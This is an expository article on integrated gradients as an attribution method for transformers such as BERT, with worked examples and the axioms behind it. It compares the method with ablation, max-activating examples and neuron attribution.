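# Integrated gradients for transformers, compared with max-activating examples and neuron attribution

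## What attribution asks of a transformer

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining a single output of a neural network, such as the probability of a word. It takes the difference between that output and the output on a neutral input, and divides this difference among the features of the original input. Each feature's share is its attribution. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published the method in 2017 for deep networks in general. Researchers have since applied it to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to score both input words and internal neurons.

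A simpler way to study a neuron is to search a large body of text for the passages that activate it most and read them. Understanding how these methods relate requires knowing a few parts of the transformer.

### One sentence through BERT

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer. BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues described in *BERT* (2018), is a transformer that fills in missing words. For example, it can be given "The capital of Ireland is __", where the right answer is "Dublin". Dai, Dong and colleagues used this example in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), where they studied a version called BERT-base-cased.

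BERT first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A special mask token fills the blank, a classification marker goes at the front of the sentence, and a separator goes at the end. Each token has a learned vector, called its token embedding, which is 768 numbers long in this version. BERT adds a vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to, since the model can take two sentences at once. The sum enters the first of twelve blocks. The rest of the computation is arithmetic on vectors, which makes gradients possible because an embedding, unlike a word, can be changed slightly.

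Each block has two parts. One of them, attention, is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. For the vector at the blank, each of several attention heads computes a weight for every position, with the weights summing to one. The head then applies a learned linear transformation to the vectors at those positions and returns their weighted sum. Whatever "Ireland" contributes to the answer must therefore reach the blank through attention, in one block or over several.

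The other part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, passes each of them through a nonlinear function called GELU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to 768. An MLP neuron is one of those 3,072 coordinates, taken after the nonlinearity and before the projection back. Its activation is the value it has at one token of one text. The twelve blocks together hold 36,864 neurons. With bias terms left out, the MLP's output for an input vector $h$ is

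$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_i n_i\,v_i,\qquad n_i=g(h\cdot k_i),$$

where $g$ is the nonlinear function, $n_i$ the activation of neuron $i$, $k_i$ its column of the first matrix and $v_i$ its row of the second. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave these vectors the names key and value. The key determines when the neuron fires, and the value is what the neuron then writes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) works from the same decomposition, with a hidden layer typically four times as wide as the model, as it is in BERT.

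*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for measuring at the MLP's hidden layer rather than at its output. If the hidden layer had no nonlinearity, one could rotate its activations and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the output, so no single coordinate would have a particular meaning. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately prevents this, which makes individual neurons more likely to be meaningful.

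Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector they work on, so the vector at any position is a running total of the embedding and everything added there since. Interpretability researchers call this total the residual stream. In BERT, as in the original transformer, a normalisation step rescales the total after every addition. Modern models, as Ferrando and colleagues note, normalise only the inputs to attention and the MLP, so the total remains a plain sum.

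After the last block, BERT uses the vector at the blank to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, and "Dublin" has the highest if the model predicts correctly. To classify text instead, such as film reviews, one trains a small output layer that takes the vector of the classification marker and computes one logit per label.

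An attribution method divides one such number, and the choice of number affects the attributions. The probability of "Dublin" can rise because its own logit rises or because the logits of its rivals fall. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used unnormalised scores to generate images typical of a class. Dai and colleagues used the probability. Another option is the difference between two logits, such as "Dublin" minus "Belfast", in which case the attributions explain why one scored higher than the other.

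Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by choosing 15 percent of the tokens in each text at random and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced only 80 percent of the chosen tokens with the mask token, replaced 10 percent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged, because the mask token does not occur when people later fine-tune the model for other tasks. A decoder, the design of the GPT and Llama models, learns to predict the next token, and each position can use only itself and earlier positions. The Ireland sentence suits both designs because the blank comes last, so a decoder gives its answer at the position of "is". In "The capital of __ is Dublin", BERT can use "Dublin" to fill the blank, but a decoder cannot because "Dublin" comes later, so any sound attribution for the decoder's guess at the blank must give "Dublin" a score of zero.

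### Gradients and ablation

The gradient of an output has one entry per input number. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all the entries in a single backward pass, so gradients require little compute.

Simonyan and colleagues spelled out why one might read them as importance. Suppose the score were linear, $S(x)=w\cdot x+b$. The size of each weight in $w$ would then show how much the corresponding feature matters, and $w$ is exactly the gradient. A deep network is not linear, but close to any particular input $x_0$ a linear function approximates it, with

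$$w=\left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

So the gradient at $x_0$ can be used in place of the weights. In an image, the pixels with the largest gradient entries are those where a small change moves the score most. In text, each token has 768 entries. Researchers reduce them to one number by taking either the length of that vector, which has no sign, or its dot product with the token's embedding, which can be negative.

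The gradient gives only a first guess at a token's importance, because the approximation holds only near the actual input. "Ireland" could be indispensable to the answer "Dublin" and still have a gradient close to zero. When "Dublin" has probability $p$, the derivative of $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$. The tokens that make a model confident therefore tend to get small gradients. The softmax alone shrinks all tokens' scores alike, but functions deeper in the network can flatten out for one token and not for another, which also makes the ranking of tokens wrong. This flattening is called saturation. Integrated gradients addresses it by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, an input that represents "no information", to the real input.

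A more direct approach is ablation, which replaces a token or an activation with a neutral value and measures how the output changes. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, describes the method for tokens. The model runs on the full sentence to give a probability $p$, then runs again with token $i$ removed or masked to give $p_i$, and the token's score is the drop $p-p_i$. For a neuron, the neutral value may be zero or the neuron's mean over a set of texts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, mainly use the mean and warn that zeros may produce activations unlike those the model normally has.

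Ablation is also the usual test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Bau Lab calls it "ground truth", which seems too strong, because a sentence with a token missing is an unusual input, and removing tokens one at a time can count the same effect twice. If BERT predicts "Dublin" with probability 0.9 only when both "capital" and "Ireland" are present, removing either one may lower that probability by nearly 0.9, and the two drops then add up to almost 1.8.

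### Three questions about the same sentence

With these parts in place, one can put three different questions to the model.

1. Which input tokens produced this output? (token attribution)
2. What kind of text makes this neuron fire? (max-activating examples)
3. Which neurons produced this output? (neuron attribution)

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines token attribution as giving each input position one score for a single prediction. Some methods also give the score a sign, positive for a token that raised the prediction and negative for one that lowered it. For the Ireland sentence, "The", "capital", "of", "Ireland", "is" and the special tokens each get a score. BERT might predict "Dublin" from "Ireland" alone, because the two words so often occur together. A faithful attribution would then give "capital" a low score, even though an English reader would expect "capital" and "Ireland"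 to score highest.

The search for max-activating examples starts from a neuron instead. Dai and colleagues attributed the Ireland fact to two neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10, and looked at which web texts activated the pair most and least. A text about a trip to Dublin, "the capital and largest city of Ireland", had the highest average activation, 6.36. A text about enjoying the "Dublin experience" in Ireland's famed city had the lowest, −0.30. (GELU never returns less than about −0.17, so these values probably come from before the nonlinearity.) The pair seems to respond to the relation between a country and its capital and not just to the two names. But the search covered at most ten texts, all mentioning both Ireland and Dublin, so finding out what else activates these neurons would require searching a large general collection.

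Neuron attribution goes back to the single sentence and scores each neuron by how much it contributed to the prediction "Dublin". Dai and colleagues did this with a form of integrated gradients that raises a neuron from zero to its actual activation. They then compared several phrasings of each fact and kept about four neurons per fact. Arora and colleagues scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder, by their contribution to the model's choice between "are" and "is" after "The parents". They averaged such scores over 300 pairs of sentences, but each score was first computed for one prediction.

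Both kinds of attribution concern a particular output on a particular input, while max-activating examples describe a neuron's behaviour across a collection of texts. Ferrando and colleagues divide their survey in much the same way. They place attribution to inputs and to components under locating what is responsible for a prediction, and maximally activating inputs under decoding the information a model represents. Simonyan and colleagues had already separated the two for images. They generated a picture, "not specific to any particular image", that maximises a class score, and they also mapped the influential pixels in a given photograph.

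A high token score for "Ireland" doesn't show which neurons contributed to the prediction, since almost any division of work among the neurons could produce that score. Knowing which neurons contributed also doesn't show which tokens mattered, because by the time a neuron in layer 9 acts on the blank, attention has mixed several tokens into the vector there.

The gap between firing and contributing follows from the MLP formula. In a model whose residual stream is a plain sum, the direct contribution of neuron $i$ to the logit of "Dublin" is

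$$n_i\,(v_i\cdot u_{\text{Dublin}}),$$

where $u_{\text{Dublin}}$ is the vector that the output layer uses for that token (a final normalisation rescales this somewhat). Max-activating examples bear on $n_i$ only. Take a neuron with activation 6 whose value vector has a product of 0.01 with $u_{\text{Dublin}}$. It adds 0.06 to the logit. Another with activation 0.5 and a product of 1 adds 0.5, eight times as much, and a negative product would make a strongly firing neuron count against "Dublin". Neurons also act indirectly, through later blocks, which the formula leaves out.

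Dai and colleagues selected neurons for each fact in two ways, by attribution and by activation alone, and then set the selected neurons to zero. This lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 percent for neurons chosen by attribution and 1.47 percent for those chosen by activation. The experiment measured activation on the fact's own prompts, not on top examples from a large collection, so it is only indirect evidence about max-activating examples.

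Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They had a language model describe neurons and other internal features, using either the texts that activate a feature or the tokens it promotes in the output. Descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting which new sentences would activate the feature, but generally worse at identifying what the model wrote when the researchers amplified it, including for MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One feature fires mainly on sentences about business and competition, yet amplifying it makes the model write about war. Its top examples alone would have suggested a finance feature, but its inputs and outputs together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

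## How integrated gradients are computed

A function with a single input is enough to show the failure that integrated gradients repairs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common nonlinear function in neural networks. It returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. So $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that.

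With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$, the only input, must account for all of the rise. But the function is flat at $x=2$, so the gradient there is 0, and an attribution based on it gives $x$ no credit. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) traces such failures to the ReLU, which has a zero gradient whenever it is off, even though its being off can affect the output. In this example, the ReLU is off at $x=2$, which is why $f$ reaches 1.

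Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the full rise in the function's output.

The same thing happens in real networks. A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, starts with a black image and brightens it in small steps until it becomes a photograph of a fireboat. An image classifier's probability for "fireboat" largely levels off over the last two fifths of the steps and ends at about 40 percent.

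### The formula

For an input $x$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_n$, a baseline $x'$ and a chosen output $F$, the integrated gradient of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ marks a position on the straight line from the baseline to the input. At $\alpha=0$ the point $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ is the baseline, at $\alpha=1$ it is the input, and at $\alpha=0.5$ every feature is halfway between its two values. The fraction under the integral is the gradient entry for feature $i$ at that point. Since $\alpha$ covers an interval of length one, the integral is the average of this entry along the line.

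The factor in front is the distance that feature $i$ travels. A rate of change multiplied by a distance gives a change, so the score is in the same units as the output. If a feature has the same value in the input and the baseline, this distance is zero, so the feature always scores zero, however much the output depends on it.

In BERT, the features are the coordinates of the token embeddings, and they all move along the line together. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding as the baseline for text, although other choices are possible. The vectors between the baseline and the input usually don't match any real word, but the network can still compute an output and a gradient for them.

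### Why the scores add up

The scores of all features sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, the property known as completeness. The proof needs only the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write the output along the line as a function of $\alpha$ alone:

$$g(\alpha)=F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big).$$

When $\alpha$ grows, each feature changes at the constant rate $x_i-x'_i$. By the chain rule, the output then changes at the rate

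$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The right side becomes the sum of the integrated gradients, because one can integrate each term separately and take out the constant $x_i-x'_i$. The left side, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, is $g(1)-g(0)$. Hence

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x)=g(1)-g(0)=F(x)-F(x').$$

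Sundararajan and colleagues require $F$ to be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. This allows the kinks that ReLUs produce, but the proof fails if $F$ has jumps. For example, if $F$ were the predicted label, coded as 0 or 1, its gradient would be zero wherever it existed, so every score would be zero even if the label changed along the line. This is a reason to attribute a probability or a logit instead.

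Integrated gradients can still be undefined if the line runs along a kink. For example, $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has no gradient at any point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). BERT avoids this problem because its GELU activation is smooth.

Many other ways of dividing the difference also satisfy completeness, so singling out integrated gradients requires further axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of such axioms.

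Applying the chain rule again at each hidden layer extends the same proof to the inside of the network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) does this to divide the difference among individual routes from input to output. Summing over all routes from one input feature gives that feature's integrated gradient, and summing over all routes through one hidden neuron gives that neuron's contribution.

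### A worked example

Take the function

$$F(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2+2x_1$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to $6+4=10$. The two gradient entries are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}=x_2+2,\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_2}=x_1.$$

The points on the line are $(2\alpha,3\alpha)$, so the entries there are $3\alpha+2$ and $2\alpha$. The scores are

$$\text{IG}_1=2\int_0^1(3\alpha+2)\,d\alpha=2\times 3.5=7,$$

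$$\text{IG}_2=3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha=3\times 1=3,$$

and they sum to 10, as completeness requires.

A simpler method, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's value by the corresponding gradient entry at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point because people who work with linear models routinely inspect the product of each coefficient and its feature value. At (2, 3) the gradient entries are 5 and 2, so the scores are $2\times5=10$ and $3\times2=6$. The scores sum to 16, but the output is 10.

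The extra 6 comes from the product $x_1x_2$. Both methods give $x_1$ the 4 from the term $2x_1$. The product contributes 6 to the output, and this contribution depends on both features. Integrated gradients gives each feature half of it, while gradient times input gives each feature the whole 6.

*Not Just a Black Box* describes gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. In this example the estimate is exact, because $F$ is linear in each feature when the other stays fixed. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 6. But these scores can't serve as shares of the output, because they can add up to more than the whole, just as the drops for "capital" and "Ireland" could add up to more than the probability of "Dublin". In a deep network the estimate can also be far off, as it is for $f$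 above, where gradient times input gives 0 and the true drop is 1.

### From the integral to a sum

For a network like BERT nobody can work out the integral by hand. In practice one computes the gradient at $m$ points on the line and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues use a Riemann sum with equally spaced points, each at the right end of its interval:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)\approx(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

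Each point costs one forward and one backward pass, however many features there are.

In the worked example, the right endpoints $k/m$ average $\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2m}$ instead of $\tfrac12$. The scores are then $7+3/m$ and $3+3/m$, which sum to $10+6/m$. Using the midpoint of each interval removes the error, since the midpoints average exactly $\tfrac12$.

| Calculation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
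|---|---|---|---|
| Exact integral | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Right endpoints, 1 step | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Right endpoints, 10 steps | 7.3 | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Right endpoints, 100 steps | 7.03 | 3.03 | 10.06 |
| Midpoints, any number of steps | 7 | 3 | 10 |

When the integral is approximated with a single step at the right endpoint, the gradient is computed only at the input itself. With a zero baseline, the result is gradient times input, which is the crudest version of integrated gradients.

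The midpoint rule is exact here because both gradient entries change linearly along the line, but it is not exact in general. The TensorFlow tutorial has a second example of saturation, a function that equals $x$ up to 0.8 and stays at 0.8 afterwards. With four steps from 0 to 1, the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the last, so the score is 0.75 instead of 0.8.

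The more efficient Gauss–Legendre rule uses unequally spaced points and gives them different weights. With $m$ points it is exact for any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$, and with one point it is the midpoint rule. Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, built networks for graph data entirely out of polynomials, so eight points were enough to make the integral exact up to rounding. This exactness is not guaranteed for transformers because softmax is not a polynomial. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, still uses the rule by default, and its *Integrated Gradients* page lists a default of 50 steps.

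### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the scores within 5 percent of $F(x)-F(x')$. They advise checking the sum each time and adding steps if the error is too large. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly nonlinear. That model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The TensorFlow tutorial warns that an accurate result can take thousands of steps.

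The error depends on how quickly the gradient changes along the line. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, derive an approximate bound for the left-endpoint rule. Let $h_i(\alpha)$ be feature $i$'s gradient entry multiplied by $x_i-x'_i$. With $m$ equal steps, the error in that feature's score is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2m}\times\text{average of }|h_i'(\alpha)|.$$

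In the worked example, $h_1=4+6\alpha$ and $h_2=6\alpha$. Both have slope 6, which gives an error of $3/m$, the same size as the errors in the table. Doubling the number of steps should therefore roughly halve the error.

Swain and Singhi also measured the gap between the sum of the scores and $F(x)-F(x')$ for InceptionV3, an image classifier, on about 40,000 photographs. The gap was 70.8 percent of the true difference with 16 steps, 37.4 with 32, 16.6 with 64 and 6.6 with 128. Even 128 steps therefore missed the 5 percent target on average, and the lower end of the 2017 range would have been far too low for this network. They reduced the gap at 16 steps to 40.4 percent by placing more of the points near $\alpha=0.1$, where the image becomes bright enough to affect the classifier and the gradients change fastest, but this made almost no difference at 128 steps (6.5 percent).

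Checking the sum takes only two more outputs, but individual scores can be wrong even when the sum passes. Feng and colleagues prove that the gap between the sum and the difference in outputs equals the numerical error in the total. Swain and Singhi point out that errors in single features can cancel, so the true error may be larger. For $F=x_1+x_1^2-x_2^2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the exact scores are 2 and −1. Approximating the integral with one right-endpoint step gives 3 and −2. Both pairs sum to 1, the correct difference, so the wrong scores pass the check.

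Another check is to recompute the scores with twice as many steps. In this example they move to 2.5 and −1.5, a clear sign that one step was not enough. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which applies the method to models of the Earth system, reports the gap in the sum and the correlation between scores from $m$ and $2m$ steps. The correlation is a weaker check than comparing the values, because it stays high if all scores are wrong by the same factor.

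A stable token ranking is also weak evidence that the attributions are accurate. In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) attributed a language model's uncertainty about an answer, measured from 0 to 1, to the tokens of the prompt. They used Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over randomly sampled baselines and points on the line. On four test prompts, drawing more samples hardly changed the order of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.995), but the sum of the attributions was off by a median of 0.065, above their tolerance of 0.01. Ordinary integrated gradients, with one baseline matched to each prompt and many more points on the line, reduced the gap to about 0.00001 at most. Four prompts is a small sample, but the result is a good reason to compare the values as well as the order before drawing conclusions from the size of a score.

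### What a score means

A feature's integrated gradient is its share of the difference between the model's outputs on the prompt and on a baseline. In an example from Achara and colleagues, the model's uncertainty is 0.6 on the prompt and 0.2 on the baseline, so the features' scores add up to the difference of 0.4 and don't account for the baseline's 0.2.

If the output at the baseline is close to zero, one can read the scores as shares of the output itself. Sundararajan and colleagues did so for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 percent of the prediction, and all other pairs for −3 percent.

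With other baselines, this reading can be badly wrong. Feng and colleagues show a molecule that their network correctly classified as non-mutagenic, although nearly all of its atoms had attributions for that class that were negative or close to zero. The atoms had lowered the class's score compared with the baseline, but it was still high enough for the network to choose that class.

A positive score means that moving the feature from its baseline value to its actual value raised the output, averaged over the line, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. *Manually calculating integrated gradient*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, has a small example of both signs:

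$$F(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

From (0, 0) to (3, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores are 1.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$. The outer ReLU is off for the first half of the line, so only the second half contributes to the scores. Setting $x_2$ to zero at (3, 1) would raise the output from 1 to 2, so the effect of $x_2$ there is −1, twice its score.

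For a transformer, adding up the scores of a token's 768 coordinates gives one signed score per token and leaves the total unchanged. Achara and colleagues instead rank tokens by the length of each token's vector of scores. These lengths have no sign and don't sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline.

A feature can affect the output even when its score is zero. Liu and colleagues use the function $d=a+b-ab$ to show how positive and negative effects can cancel. With a zero baseline, the score of $a$ is $a-ab/2$, which is zero whenever $b=2$. At $a=1$ and $b=2$, the output is 1 and integrated gradients attributes all of it to $b$, yet setting $a$ to zero would double the output.

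## The axioms behind the method and what they prove

Completeness alone does not make an attribution sensible. A method could assign the whole difference in output to the first word of every sentence, and the scores would still add up to that difference. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed axioms, properties that any sound attribution should have, and argued that integrated gradients is the natural method that satisfies all of them.

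Sundararajan and colleagues chose axioms because a bad test result can come from the test, the model or the attribution method, and they found no test that could separate these causes. One common test changes the pixels with the highest scores and measures how far the classifier's output drops, but the output may drop only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. Another measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box around the object, which penalizes the method for highlighting the background even when the classifier relied on it.

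### Six axioms and how methods break them

Suppose the input and the baseline differ in just one feature, and the outputs differ as well. *Sensitivity(a)* requires that feature to have a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this axiom on $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where it gives $x$ no credit for the rise from 0 to 1. Two older methods for image networks, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, break it too. They send a signal back from the output as ordinary backpropagation does, but drop it at any ReLU where it is negative. Take the function

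$$F(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

which served earlier as an example of a negative score. Since $x_2$ can only lower the output, its signal is never positive and it always scores zero. Yet if $x_1$ stays at 3 and $x_2$ goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1.

*Sensitivity(b)*, or the dummy axiom, covers the opposite case. It requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend. Splitting the score equally among all features breaks this axiom, and so does one version of SHAP. SHAP is a popular method that scores a feature by its average effect when it is added to a set of other features. This version defines the output for a set as the average output over data that match the set's values. Suppose the function is $x_1$, but $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ in the data. Either feature is then enough to determine the output,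 so $x_2$ gets half the credit even though the function does not depend on it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers with results of this kind.

*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks have the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, however different they are inside. Integrated gradients satisfies this because a gradient depends only on the function. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT, which pass scores back from the output layer by layer, don't satisfy it. To get around saturation, they replace the gradient at each unit with a kind of discrete slope. In DeepLIFT, this slope is the change in the unit's output between baseline and input, divided by the change in what enters the unit.

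Sundararajan and colleagues show the failure by writing the function above in a second way:

$$G(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The expressions inside the outer ReLU differ only when $x_1<1$, where both networks output 0, so $F$ and $G$ are the same function. One can calculate DeepLIFT's scores by hand for the baseline (0, 0) and the input (3, 1).

- In $F$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 0.5. Of the change in that value, $x_1$ contributes 3 and $x_2$ contributes −1, so the scores are 1.5 and −0.5.
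- In $G$, the value entering the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, a slope of 1. Here $x_1$ contributes 2 and $x_2$ contributes −1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP's scores also differ between the two, and say this is because the chain rule does not hold for discrete slopes. It does hold for a chain of single numbers, because the intermediate difference cancels. The problem arises when several inputs meet in one unit. The slope through that unit then depends on its starting value, which is −1 in one network and 0 in the other. Training could produce either network, so it would be odd for the explanation to depend on which one it produced.

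Implementation invariance suits questions about inputs better than questions about neurons, because anyone studying neurons wants to know about the implementation. Two networks that compute the same function need not have the same neurons.

*Linearity* means that if a network's output is $aF+bG$, its scores are $a$ times those of $F$ plus $b$ times those of $G$. Unsigned scores violate this axiom. With baseline 0 and input 1, the functions $x$ and $-x$ would both score 1, although their sum is always zero and must score 0. Linearity makes it easier to compare two answers from a transformer, because the scores for the logit of "Dublin" minus the scores for the logit of "Belfast" are exactly the scores for the difference between the logits. Scores for probabilities can't be obtained by combining scores for logits in this way, because the softmax is not linear.

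Gradient times input fails *completeness*, since its scores in the earlier example summed to 16 but the output rose by only 10. Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger form of sensitivity(a), because if only one feature changes, it must receive the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this is true of integrated gradients but not of complete methods in general. A rule that gives the first word all the credit is complete, yet it gives the second word none even when only the second word has changed. Integrated gradients avoids this because an unchanged feature always scores zero.

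The last axiom is *symmetry preservation*. If swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they must have equal scores. Integrating the gradient along a path that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ can break this axiom. For the function $x_1x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output stays at 0 while $x_1$ rises, then increases to 1 while $x_2$ rises, so $x_2$ gets all the credit.

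### From cost sharing to the straight line

Raising one feature at a time is an example of a path method. Any path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input defines one, with scores

$$A_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

All path methods satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients by claiming first that only path methods satisfy these four axioms, and then that the straight line is the only path that also preserves symmetry.

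The first claim comes from economics. In a cost-sharing problem, $F(x)$ is the cost of a project that meets the demands $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of several participants, and a method divides that cost among them. Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that if the shares satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, the method is a path method or a weighted average of path methods, using only paths along which no demand decreases. The straight-line path gives the method that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley described in 1974. In that method, all demands grow from zero in proportion, and each participant pays the marginal cost of its own demand at every stage.

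For the second claim, suppose that $x_1$ lags behind $x_2$ along some stretch of the path, while both rise from $a$ to $b$. Choose a function that equals $(x_1-a)(x_2-a)$ when both features are between $a$ and $b$ and is constant along the rest of the path. Swapping the features does not change the function. But its slope is $x_2-a$ in $x_1$ and $x_1-a$ in $x_2$, so the lagging feature has the steeper slope along that stretch and gets the higher score. To avoid this for every such function, the path must keep the two features equal throughout, as a straight line does.

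Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averages over several paths can also satisfy all six axioms. The main example is the Shapley–Shubik method, on which SHAP is based. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages the resulting scores over all $n!$ orders. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), it assigns 0.5 to each feature, while integrated gradients assigns 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$.

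| Path | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Average of the two orders (Shapley–Shubik) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the straight line the points are $(\alpha,3\alpha)$, so $x_1$ is always the smaller value and the output depends only on it. Switching on one feature at a time keeps the minimum at 0 until both are on, so whichever feature is switched on second gets the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results "somewhat subjective".

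The methods disagree because Shapley–Shubik uses the function only at the corners, where each feature has either its baseline value or its actual value. There the two features are interchangeable, because the output is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The symmetry axiom above doesn't apply, since the features have different values, 1 and 3. This also explains how *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* (2019) can claim that Shapley values are the only method that satisfies a similar list of axioms. The choice of method depends on whether the function's behaviour between the corners should count. For a word, which is either in the sentence or not, using only the corners is arguably more natural.

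Another argument against Shapley–Shubik is that it takes too much computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, which can be ordered in far too many ways to compute them all. But ten tokens have only 1,024 combinations of present and absent, and a transformer can be run on every one. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that mixtures of input and baseline will be unlike anything in the training data, but the points on the straight path used by integrated gradients have the same problem.

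### Gaps in the proof and later repairs

Friedman's theorem doesn't apply directly to neural networks. Lundstrom and colleagues list its assumptions: zero demand costs nothing, the cost function has a continuous gradient, more demand never lowers the cost, and no participant has a negative share. But a network's output can fall when a feature's value increases, and its attributions can be negative.

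Their counterexample again uses the function $x_1x_2$, this time with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) up to (0, 1), across to (1, 1) and down to (1, 0). The second leg adds 1 to the score for $x_1$, and the third subtracts 1 from the score for $x_2$, so the scores are 1 and −1. This method satisfies implementation invariance, sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. But on a path where no feature turns back, $x_2$ would stay at 0 and both scores would be zero, so no average of such paths can produce these scores. Lundstrom and colleagues say it is an open question whether some method satisfies the four axioms without being an average of path methods of any kind.

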